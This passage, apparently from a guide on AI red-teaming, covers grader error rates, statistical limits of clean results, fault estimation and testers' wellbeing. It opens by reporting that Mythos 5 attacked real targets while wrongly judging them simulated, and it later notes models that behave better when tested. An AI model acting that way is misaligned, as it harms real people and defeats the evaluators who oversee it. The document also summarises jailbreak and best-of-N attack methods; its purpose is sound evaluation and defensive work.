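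Relying on the model's own account of whether a target is real would also be a mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. A supervisor who accepts such reasoning may let a real attack continue.

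AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It was then able to resume most of its testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI has also released Transect, a tool which it says helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide what to investigate closely.

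AISI (2026) now says that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. For the bakery, telling the attacker not to place orders is therefore not enough if it can reach the real ordering system. The attacker should work on a copy of the website that has no connection to the shops or the open internet. If it tries to contact anything else, a monitoring program should stop the run and wake someone who can authorize it to continue.

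## Grading outputs and sorting findings

When the bakery's attacker has finished its conversations by morning, someone has to decide which of them went wrong. Participants in Weidinger and colleagues' study spent about as long judging as attacking, and automated attacks produce far more replies to judge. *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes a trial in which one operator used an agent built by Dreadnode to run 674 attacks on a Meta model in about three hours. At six minutes a reply, one person would need 67 hours to read the results.

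Programmes therefore use automated graders. Dreadnode's paper, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), lists more than 130 of them. In the trial, the model that wrote the attacks also judged whether they had worked. The operator's main job then becomes triage, including identifying which "critical" findings are only grader mistakes.

### Measuring a grader's mistakes

Suppose the bakery's attacker produces 20,000 transcripts, and 2 per cent of them contain a violation. All the figures in this example are invented.

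| | Grader flags it | Grader passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| No violation | 980 | 18,620 | 19,600 |
| Total | 1,340 | 18,660 | 20,000 |

Three measures describe this grader:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of violations that it flags: 360 of 400, or 90 per cent.
- **Specificity** is the share of harmless transcripts that it passes: 18,620 of 19,600, or 95 per cent.
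- **Precision** is the share of its flags that are real violations: 360 of 1,340, or 27 per cent.

Precision is low because harmless transcripts outnumber violations by 49 to one, so wrongly flagging even 5 per cent of the harmless ones produces 980 false alarms. Reading every transcript would take 2,000 hours. People need only 134 hours to read the flagged ones, at six minutes each, but they spend nearly three-quarters of that time on harmless conversations. Raising specificity from 95 to 99 per cent would cut the reading to about 56 hours.

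The grader is right about 94.9 per cent of the transcripts, which sounds good until one notices that a grader that passed everything would be right about 98 per cent. Cohen's kappa allows for this by measuring agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the share of cases on which two graders agree, and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each flags something. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Compared with the true answers, a grader that passes everything scores 0, and the bakery's grader scores about 0.40.

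In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) used an automated grader to judge how ten chatbots treated users' well-being in 48,540 simulated conversations. On a sample, the grader agreed with the majority of outside experts in 83.3 per cent of cases. Chance would have given about 50 per cent, so kappa is (0.833 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.667, which is two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Only 36 conversations had more than one expert reviewer, so the 83.3 per cent figure probably represents 30 matches out of 36. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 68 and 92 per cent.

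Kappa is harder to interpret when violations are rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep their tasks, compared automated graders with three people on 200 agent runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the people's majority verdict 98 per cent of the time on whether the agent had made unauthorised changes to its computing environment, such as installing unrequested packages, but kappa was −0.01.

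The paper attributes such scores largely to a statistical paradox. When nearly every run is clean, chance agreement is close to 100 per cent, so a few disagreements can sharply lower kappa. However, on 200 runs, 98 per cent agreement and a kappa of −0.01 can occur together only if the grader and the people never flagged the same run, for instance if they flagged two each. The grader then caught none of the violations, which the 98 per cent figure doesn't show. There were also too few violations in the sample to tell whether it is a poor grader. Publishing the four counts, as in the bakery's table, would make both points clear.

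### Estimating the true number of violations

If the bakery's staff read only the flagged transcripts, they can measure the grader's precision but not its sensitivity, because they would find the same 360 violations whether the grader had missed 40 others or 400. This is another reason to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

With both error rates known, the bakery can also correct the raw flag rate, which is 6.7 per cent:

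true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017/0.85, or 2 per cent. The numerator removes the false alarms that would appear if every transcript were harmless. The denominator is the rate at which the grader flags violations minus the rate at which it flags harmless transcripts. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for imperfect medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for automated graders.

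The error rates come from a calibration set, a group of transcripts that both people and the grader have judged. Sensitivity depends only on the violations and specificity only on the harmless transcripts, so the set can contain a much larger share of violations than the campaign does. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the margin of error, which can be wide when violations are rare. If the bakery calibrates on 200 violations and 200 harmless transcripts, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from 0 to 5 per cent. With 2,000 harmless transcripts it narrows to between 0.8 and 3.1 per cent, but reading those takes 200 hours.

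For a single campaign, the bakery's staff could make better use of the 200 hours by reading all 1,340 flagged transcripts and 660 of the unflagged ones. If they found one violation among the 660, they would estimate about 28 misses and 388 violations in total, with violations plausibly in 1.8 to 2.6 per cent of all transcripts. They would have about a one-in-four chance of finding none, and even then the grader could have missed around 85 violations.

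The correction formula is more attractive when one calibration can serve many campaigns. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this is possible in principle if the grader's error rates stay the same across target models. It also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak. With 60 per cent sensitivity and 55 per cent specificity, the formula's denominator would be only 0.15, so an error of one percentage point in the flag rate would move the estimate by almost seven points.

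### How automated graders fail on attacks

The error rates seem to vary. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined replies from four models under five kinds of attack. People rated 6,642 of the replies that one automated grader had classed as harmful, using a scale from 1 to 5. They judged only 1,437 (22 per cent) harmful, even though they counted instructions that would fail in practice if the model had clearly tried to comply. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.)

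The researchers then gave four other graders a balanced sample of harmful and harmless replies. On average, they did only slightly better than chance, and their accuracy varied with the attack and the target model. One grader correctly graded 45 per cent of one model's replies to plain harmful requests and 58 per cent of another's.

These figures measure the graders' accuracy only on replies that one automated grader had already flagged, not on everything a campaign produces. The sample therefore left out most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to judge. Nobody labelled the replies that the first grader had passed, so the number of violations it missed is unknown. The results are most relevant to triage, where people read only what a grader has flagged.

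False alarms also distort comparisons between attacks. One of the five methods generates up to 10,000 replies to variants of a request and keeps the one that looks most harmful. If a grader wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless replies and its errors are independent, there is a 99 per cent chance that it will flag at least one of a hundred harmless replies. The attack then appears to have succeeded even though every reply was harmless. In one comparison, this method had the highest success rate before the researchers adjusted for the grader's precision and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each harmful goal before counting the attack on that goal as a success.

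A second grader may help less if it shares the first one's mistakes. Suppose the bakery runs another grader with the same error rates over its 1,340 flags and keeps only those that both graders flag. If their mistakes were independent, 373 flags would remain, 324 of them real, and people could read them in 37 hours. If the second grader repeated half of the first one's false alarms, 814 flags would remain. In either case, the bakery would lose another 36 violations that the first grader had caught. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that graders do share mistakes. One grader's accuracy fell to 17 per cent on replies that the other three had all misjudged.

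Other graders are too lenient. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts checked an automated grader on 270 replies. The grader flagged 10 harmless replies and missed 26 violations, mostly subtle ones. The paper's other figures imply about 195 violations in total, so the grader missed roughly 13 per cent of them. The paper gives the rate as one in ten because it divides the 26 by all 270 replies.

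The same paper reports a precision of 94.4 per cent, but about 72 per cent of the replies in its sample were violations, compared with 2 per cent of the bakery's. A grader with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a precision of about 12 per cent on the bakery's transcripts. To interpret a grader's advertised precision, a buyer needs to know how common violations were in the test.

The language and topic of a conversation also affect how consistently models grade it. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models judge the same conversations in English and five other languages on six qualities, including safety, helpfulness and cultural sensitivity. The models were more consistent about violence and other overt harms than about advice in regulated fields such as finance. On such advice,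 one model gave the same safety verdict across languages 98.7 per cent of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09, because it rated almost everything safe. If the bakery's customers write in Hindi, the bakery needs to calibrate its grader on Hindi conversations.

### Writing the grading rules

An automated grader can only be as good as the rule it applies, and experts are most useful in writing that rule. In November 2026 Scale AI, which sells red-teaming to AI developers, published its method for judging whether a model helps with cyberattacks in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026). In this method, graders give each conversation two scores.

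Graders score the user's request and the reply separately. They score the request before they see the reply, because the more dangerous the reply is, the more malicious the request looks. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. A user who gets working code still has to find a target, while one who gets only an explanation must also write the code.

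Together, the scores determine severity. A working tool that scans for weaknesses is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a victim. Graders judge the conversation as a whole, since three harmless-looking answers can combine into a weapon. They also ignore cover stories, such as a user's claim to be a security tester when requesting an attack. A model also fails if it refuses a legitimate request. The scores are harder to separate in long conversations, because a user's later messages often reveal what the model replied.

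The bakery could adapt this by scoring how much the customer has disclosed and how dangerous the answer is. In the invented scale below, the product always contains the allergen.

| What the customer has said | Chatbot names the allergen | Chatbot fails to mention it | Chatbot says there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what is in a cake | Pass | Low | Medium |
| Mentions an allergy | Pass | Medium | High |
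| Says that a trace once put them in hospital | Pass | High | Critical |

The rule also has to settle borderline cases in advance. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, annotators ignored routine edits to the file that the agent was supposed to change, and marked doubtful cases of wasted computing resources as harmless. This reduces false alarms but misses more real problems. The bakery would probably want the opposite default for replies about allergies, with doubtful ones sent to a person.

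Calibration can then proceed as follows:

1. The dietitian writes the rule, with an example on each side of every dividing line.
2. She, two assistants and the automated grader judge the same 100 transcripts separately. The sample includes plenty of known violations.
3. They go through the disagreements, and she rewrites any part of the rule that people read differently.
4. Everyone judges a fresh set of transcripts. Reusing the old ones would show only that the new rule fits the cases she wrote it for.
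5. She repeats the check when the target model, the language or the type of attack changes.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues used two further checks that a small programme could copy. First, their grader judged the same 240 conversations three times and gave the same verdict each time for 82.5 per cent of them. The bakery could have a person check any conversation whose verdict changes. Second, in an internal review, experts assessing whether the grader was right could answer "unsure" if they named the exact ambiguity. Of 87 answers, 70 agreed with the grader, six disagreed and 11 were "unsure", which a yes-or-no form would not have recorded.

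### When disagreement is information

Majority votes work well when people make occasional slips. If one assistant misses a customer's mention of sesame five messages ago, two others can outvote him. Votes are less suitable when people have read the same words and still disagree.

Sometimes raters disagree because a rule is unclear, as some did in STAR. ImpactBench's outside reviewers agreed least about whether a chatbot had properly supported someone's learning, with pairs of reviewers giving the same verdict only 44.4 per cent of the time. Their comments showed that this was because some distinguished helping a learner to reason from merely listing the steps to follow. On another criterion, which rewarded chatbots for encouraging "real-world" social contact, reviewers asked whether talking to friends online counted. Settling these disagreements by vote would only have hidden the need for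 clearer definitions.

A suspiciously uniform result can also point to a faulty rule or grader. All ten models failed every conversation on seven ImpactBench criteria about interfering with users' planning. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to audit the rule and the grader before they blame the models.

Other disagreements persist even when well-trained people share a rule. In the 2026 study *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three psychiatrists used a calibrated scale to rate 360 chatbot replies about mental health on eight qualities. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where researchers usually want at least 0.40, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Some raters were consistently harsher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and the researchers used interviews to trace this to different clinical approaches. Hiring more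 psychiatrists would make the average more stable but wouldn't settle which approach the chatbot should follow.

That decision belongs to whoever is responsible for the product, and they need to see the opposing reasons as well as the average. Differences between demographic groups need similar care, because a majority can outvote the people a reply would hurt. A programme can keep each person's verdict and reason, correct careless errors, rewrite unclear rules and escalate the remaining disputes. At the bakery, the dietitian might settle whether a product is dangerous for someone with a milk allergy, while the manager decides how cautious the chatbot should be when the allergen sheet is incomplete.

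Automated graders can also expose such choices. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most replies in regulated fields unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give that kind of advice. The other graders mostly accepted these replies. Calibration can't show which verdict is correct until someone decides whether the model may give such advice.

### Deciding what to deal with first

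Even correct flags differ in importance. Dreadnode's system ranks them by combining the type of harm with a score between 0 and 1 for the success of the attack. A leaked password with a score of 0.9 or more is rated critical, while a biased reply with the same score is rated only high. People can reclassify a finding, and the system records the change. Reclassifying is useful because the automatic ranking reflects a general view of which harms are worst, and for a recruitment chatbot, bias may be the most serious fault.

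A dispute in June 2026 showed how much can depend on a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of a model with strong hacking abilities. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), US officials then heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the fault and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and the company withdrew it from public use. Anthropic later said the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks (Quartz, 2026).

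Anthropic has since published a draft scale with five levels, from informational to critical. It adds up scores for four properties of a jailbreak:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily attackers could find it.

A jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do is rated informational, whatever its other scores, so the rating depends on when it is made. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, but it would rate zero today because every scanner finds it. A programme that keeps a backlog of old findings should re-rate them from time to time.

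Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. This makes it harder for a developer to play down a fault in its own product, although people still choose the four scores. Unlike Dreadnode's users, however, reviewers can't use their own judgment to correct a rating that the formula has set too high. For a company grading itself, the stricter rule seems safer, provided that someone checks the underlying scores.

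The bakery needs only a simple version. If its staff can spare 30 hours this week, they can review 300 of the 1,340 flags. They might spend 25 hours on flags the grader rates high or critical, and five on 50 flags chosen at random from the rest. If several of those 50 are as serious as the top-ranked flags, the ranking is wrong, and the staff should correct it before reading further. In a campaign on violent extremism, a reviewer following the same ranking would read the most disturbing material first.

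## Checking that more tests give more information

Even when every verdict is right, a large campaign can provide little information. Suppose the bakery's staff collect 200 seeds, a language model writes 50 variants of each, and the attacker tries all 10,000. Many of these conversations will be almost the same test. If the chatbot warns one customer that the almond croissant contains nuts, it will probably warn another who asks the same question more politely.

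### How much near-duplicates count

Statisticians allow for this with the effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would give an equally precise estimate:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of prompts, *m* is the number per seed, and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same seed. If *ρ* is 0, two variants of a seed are no more likely to have the same result than any other two prompts, and if it is 1, all the variants of a seed succeed or fail together. If *ρ* is 0.2, the bakery's 10,000 prompts count as 10,000/(1 + 49 × 0.2), or about 926, independent tests.

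| Seeds | Variants of each | Prompts | Equivalent independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 926 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 962 |
| 400 | 25 | 10,000 | 1,724 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 3,571 |

Doubling the variants adds 10,000 conversations but only the equivalent of 36 independent tests. The 200 seeds can never count as more than 1,000 independent tests (200/0.2), however many variants the model writes. Doubling the seeds helps far more, which is a good reason to spend money on the people who write them. If the correlation were also 0.2 for Seed2Harvest, its 27,650 prompts from 1,000 seeds would count as about 4,400 independent tests.

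A programme can estimate the correlation from its own results, but outsiders usually can't. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2. Anthropic tried 328 prompts, sampled five replies to each, and found four prompts that drew a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. One of the four drew such a reply about half the time. Readers can work out what share of the prompts drew a harmful reply, but not what share of the 1,640 replies were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

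### Attackers that repeat themselves

Automated attackers can produce less varied attacks as they improve. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained one small language model to attack another and rewarded it only for success. At regular points during training, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful goals. Tava measured how much the eight differed using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together.

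Across three training runs, the share of goals on which the first attack succeeded rose from at most 4 per cent to between 58 and 81 per cent, while the average distance between attacks on the same goal fell by 36 to 40 per cent. The share of successful attacks that framed the request as fiction or a hypothetical rose from about 14 per cent early in training to 63 per cent by the end.

Part of the narrowing may come from the measure, because the attacks got longer and long texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss was 28 to 33 per cent. The experiment also had no second attacker rewarded for variety, and Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results. Still, anyone who watched only the success rate would have thought all three runs were going well.

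Variety is hard to measure with one number. Embeddings catch many of the paraphrases that a count of shared words misses, but *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that attacks with distant embeddings may still use the same style or seek the same kind of harm. Deng and colleagues also measured how far each new prompt was from its seed and from its nearest neighbour, which helps identify variants that add almost nothing.

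Another approach is to sort successful attacks into categories. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection, lists attack techniques and measures coverage, the share of them that succeed at least once. An attacker that breaks many scenarios with one trick has a high success rate but low coverage. Because coverage tends to grow with the number of successes, the study compares attackers at equal sample sizes. The study's own attacker wrote attacks from the list, which might give it an unfair advantage, so the study also reports a measure that doesn't use the list.

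Counting categories can mislead too. Suppose one campaign finds 90 faults about nuts and one about each of ten other allergens, while another finds 50 about nuts and 50 about milk. The first covers eleven allergens and the second only two. *ASPIRE* (2026) also uses the Gini–Simpson index, which is the chance that two findings picked at random belong to different categories. The index is about 19 per cent for the first campaign and 50 per cent for the second. A reader needs both the number of categories and the index, or the counts for each allergen.

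### What a clean result rules out

Suppose that none of the bakery's 10,000 conversations fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate. They call this the rule of three.

For 10,000 independent tests, the limit would be 0.03 per cent, or one failure in about 3,300 conversations. For 926, it is 0.32 per cent, or one in about 310. Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into such formulas is only a rough shortcut, and recommends statistical models made for clustered results. A common one, the beta-binomial, gives a limit of about 0.14 per cent here, still more than four times the limit the bakery would get by ignoring the duplicates.

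Whether a clean result is useful depends on how rare the harm is. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 has a 59 per cent chance of passing all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used public test set, even if the prompts are independent. Reducing the chance of a clean result below 5 per cent takes 299 prompts if the model fails on one in 100, 2,995 if it fails on one in 1,000, and 29,956 if it fails on one in 10,000. Such test sets therefore give very little evidence about rare, catastrophic failures, but they can give good evidence about common ones, which is why Kaur rejects the view that they are close to worthless.

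The rule of three also assumes that future inputs will resemble the tests, and an adversary can choose inputs that don't. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice only when a customer mixes Hindi and English in a particular way, which happens in one message in a million. Random testing will almost certainly miss this pattern, but an attacker who discovers it can use it in every message and succeed nearly every time. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the tests to actual use, a clean result sets no upper limit on failures in use.

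Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another public test set, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the test sets could still resemble what real attackers send.

When a skilled red-teamer looks for weaknesses as an adversary would, basing each of 100 messages on the previous reply, the whole exchange is one trial, not 100. A clean result, where the red-teamer finds no faults, is informative if the same procedure usually finds faults in unsafe models and seldom in acceptable ones. If it finds faults in 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, a clean result is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. If it instead finds faults in 85 per cent of acceptable models, a clean result is only one and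 a half times as likely.

Few programmes know these percentages. The bakery could estimate the percentage for unsafe models by planting faults in copies of its chatbot and seeing how often a whole campaign finds them, much as it planted faults to select testers. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would make the procedure look more reliable than it is.

### One attempt or a thousand

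OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's direct prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 0.05 per cent of attempts. An attacker who can automate attempts needs only one success. If every attempt had a 0.05 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be 1 − 0.9995^1000, or about 39 per cent.

Readers can't tell from the average how many scenarios are vulnerable, however. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios, and attacks succeed 5 per cent of the time in one of them and never in the other 99. The average is again 0.05 per cent. After 1,000 attempts on each scenario, the attacker will almost certainly have broken only the vulnerable one, which is 1 per cent of the scenarios, but the simple calculation predicts 39 per cent. Developers therefore need to publish results for each scenario as well as the average.

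Which attack method does better can depend on the number of attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on 159 harmful requests. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that randomly alters letters did worse than a specially trained attacker when each had one attempt. By 15 attempts the letter-altering method was ahead, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93 per cent of requests, compared with 75 per cent for the trained attacker, according to one of two graders.

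To avoid running 1,000 attempts on every request, Feng and colleagues tried to predict the result from 100. Applying the usual formula to each request's observed success rate gave 77 per cent for the letter-altering method, far below the true 93. The formula treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. But if each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of succeeding, there is a 90 per cent chance that 100 attempts will all fail and only a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 will. By estimating how these chances vary between requests, the researchers reduced the average error from 12.0 to 1.7 percentage points across twelve combinations of attack, target and grader.

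Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from tested prompts to untested ones. They measure how likely each test prompt is to draw out a harmful answer, even if it hasn't yet done so, and project the trend from the ten riskiest. In one set of forecasts about misuse, they used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000 and came within a factor of ten 86 per cent of the time. This lets a developer learn something about the risk even when testing produces no harmful answers. The method works only if the later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so it doesn't cover an attacker who invents a new approach.

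### Comparing success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues say that attack success rates can be compared only if they describe the same thing and measure it accurately. The comparison that gave one method 392 tries and the other only one fails the first condition. It is like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

An attack can look sophisticated just because it was tried many times. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts to an old Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak and a setting that made its replies more random. Their grader judged at least one reply harmful for 83 per cent of the prompts. Chu and colleagues had reported 88 per cent for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, each with about 50 tries. The two studies used different graders, so the five-point gap isn't reliable, but much of the jailbreak's success may have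 come from the repeated tries. Anyone who presents a new method should show that it works better than plain repetition.

Grader errors can distort a comparison even when the grader is equally accurate on both models. In one of the paper's examples, two models each fail half the time, and the grader classifies 80 per cent of each model's replies correctly. It misses more violations from one model and raises more false alarms about the other, so the reported failure rates are 46 and 60 per cent. This is another reason to recalibrate a grader for each target and attack method. A fair comparison also requires the same instructions for both models.

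Small differences take a lot of tests to detect. Kaur calculates that if a new version of a model halves the failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.5, a developer needs about 3,700 independent prompts for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100.

Some red-teaming campaigns don't need a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red-teaming is also valuable for finding examples of unexpected harm. For that purpose, it is more useful to know how many faults remain.

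### Estimating what is left to find

A discovery curve shows how the number of different faults found grows as testing continues. It usually rises quickly and then flattens, because testers find the common faults first and keep finding them again. But *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that a flattening curve does not mean that no faults are left. The curve may also flatten because the attacker has become repetitive, as Tava's did. The bakery could test this by bringing in a different kind of tester. If the curve turns upwards again, the earlier testers had run out of ideas while there were still faults to find.

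The number of faults that have appeared only once can suggest how many others are still hidden. Suppose the bakery has confirmed 60 failures, which come from 20 different faults, nine of them seen once. The Good–Turing method estimates a 9/60, or 15 per cent, chance that the next failure will reveal a new fault, if testing continues in the same way. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) shows that such estimates can vary a great deal when samples are small. If the dietitian decides that three of the nine are known faults in different words, the chance falls to 10 per cent. A related formula predicts how many new faults further testing will find, but it becomes unstable if the bakery uses it to predict beyond twice the current number of failures.

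Capture–recapture estimates the total from the overlap between two searches. Biologists use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. Suppose two teams test the same chatbot separately. One finds 40 faults, the other finds 30, and 12 are the same. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30 per cent. If it is equally good at finding the rest, its 30 faults are 30 per cent of the total:

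total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The teams have found 58 different faults between them, so about 42 remain. With numbers this small, the 95 per cent range for the total is roughly 65 to 130, even if all the assumptions hold.

The main assumption is that finding a fault doesn't make one team more or less likely to have the other team's faults as well. This is seldom true, because some faults are easier to find than others. Imagine that the chatbot has 200 faults, of which 20 are easy:

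| | Number | Found by the first team | Found by the second team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy faults | 20 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Hard faults | 180 | 24 | 18 | 2 |
| All faults | 200 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The counts are the same as before, but the true total is twice the estimate. Teams that read the same published attacks, or use the same model to write them, will probably underestimate the total in this way. If the manager tells one team to test cakes and the other to test bread, they will find few of the same faults and the estimate will be too high. Neither arrangement gives any information about faults that both teams are unable to find.

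False alarms also raise the estimate. If eight of the first team's 40 findings are grader mistakes, which the second team is unlikely to repeat, the correct calculation is 32 × 30/12, or 80. For example, *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding links between parts of a huge computer-written proof. About 82 per cent of the links found by one method, a text search, were correct, and the false ones made the estimate 22 per cent too high.

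Software engineers have used capture–recapture since 1992 to decide whether to keep inspecting a document. Takamatsu and colleagues recount how one group tested the method by putting known defects back into documents and comparing the estimates with the true number. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014), suitable estimates need at least four inspectors. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies the method to software testing by crowds and describes versions that allow for differences in how easy bugs are to find, in testers' ability, or in both. For a red-teaming programme with only two teams, the estimate is best treated as a warning that many faults may remain, not as a reason to stop testing.

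### What to publish

Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents about leading models and found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and tests behind it. None of the documents described how closely the tests were related. The table lists the information a reader needs alongside some common claims. It draws on Kaur's reporting template and on *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which adds measures of how reliably findings recur and how much they differ from known attacks.

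| Claim | What a reader also needs |
|---|---|
| "We ran 10,000 attacks" | The number of seeds, the correlation within them and the effective sample size |
| "We found no failures" | The 95 per cent upper limit, where the inputs came from, and how many planted faults the same procedure found |
| "Only 0.05 per cent of attacks succeeded" | The number of failures and attempts, the attempts allowed per scenario, and the share of scenarios broken |
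| "The new version is safer" | Instructions and attempt limits for both versions, and the grader's error rates on each |
| "We found 58 faults" | How many appeared only once, how many recurred on a retest, the discovery curve, and each team's total and overlap |
| "We covered a wide range of harms" | Tests and findings for each category, including categories with none, and how far the attacks differ from known ones |

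Most of these figures take little work to produce if the programme logs the seed, scenario, tester and verdict for every attempt. Planting faults and measuring overlap between teams take more work, because somebody has to build the faulty copies, keep the teams apart, and read the findings closely enough to decide which ones describe the same fault.

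## What the work does to the people who do it

Deciding whether two findings describe the same fault can be distressing in a campaign on child abuse or violent extremism, though not in one about almond croissants. The person doing it has to reread the worst replies side by side, and someone else has already had to write the messages that produced them.

### Producing the harm

Unlike a content moderator, who reviews material that other people made, a red-teamer has to create it. To test whether a chatbot will write racist propaganda, a red-teamer works out what a committed racist would want from it and how such a person talks. The red-teamer then writes in that voice until the chatbot complies, documents the result and starts again.

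Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call red-teaming interactional labour, because the tester produces the harmful material by playing a part in a conversation. They compare it with four occupations, and a red-teamer may face the demands of all four in one afternoon. Actors play people whose values they may detest, mental health professionals have to live with their own possible part in someone's harm, conflict photographers document terrible things, and content moderators look at such things all day.

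Pendse and colleagues argue by analogy and gather no new data on red-teamers. They start from evidence that causing harm can affect people in ways that seeing it does not. Several studies of American veterans found more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) among those who had killed someone, even after the researchers accounted for how much violence each veteran had seen. Slaughterhouse workers also have high rates of depression, anxiety and intrusive thoughts, which Pendse and colleagues link to the workers' part in killing animals.

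The main explanation is moral injury, the lasting guilt or shame that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something they believe is wrong. It differs from secondary trauma, in which contact with other people's suffering causes trauma symptoms such as nightmares and constant alertness. A moderator who watches a video of a beating risks secondary trauma, but a tester who persuades a chatbot to praise the beating may also start to question what it means to be good at doing that.

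Deceiving a chatbot may be stressful for red-teamers even though they know nobody gets hurt. In support of this, Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment in which Slater and colleagues rebuilt Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience study in virtual reality. Participants had to give a virtual woman increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. They knew she wasn't real, yet their bodies and behaviour showed stress. Those who communicated with her only by text also showed physical signs of stress, but weaker ones than those who could see and hear her.

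The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's. It shows stress during a session, but not guilt or poor sleep a month later. Much red-teaming takes place in text, where the effect was weaker. The virtual woman was also a victim, while a chatbot that writes propaganda on request is closer to an accomplice. A better parallel would be a tester who abuses a companion chatbot to see how it responds. Veterans who have killed someone know that the harm was real, and the paper's evidence can't show how much of the effect on them would remain without that knowledge.

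Still, researchers can test this idea. If writing attacks is harmful in itself, some red-teamers should feel bad about it even when the model refuses every attack.

### Before and after 45 minutes

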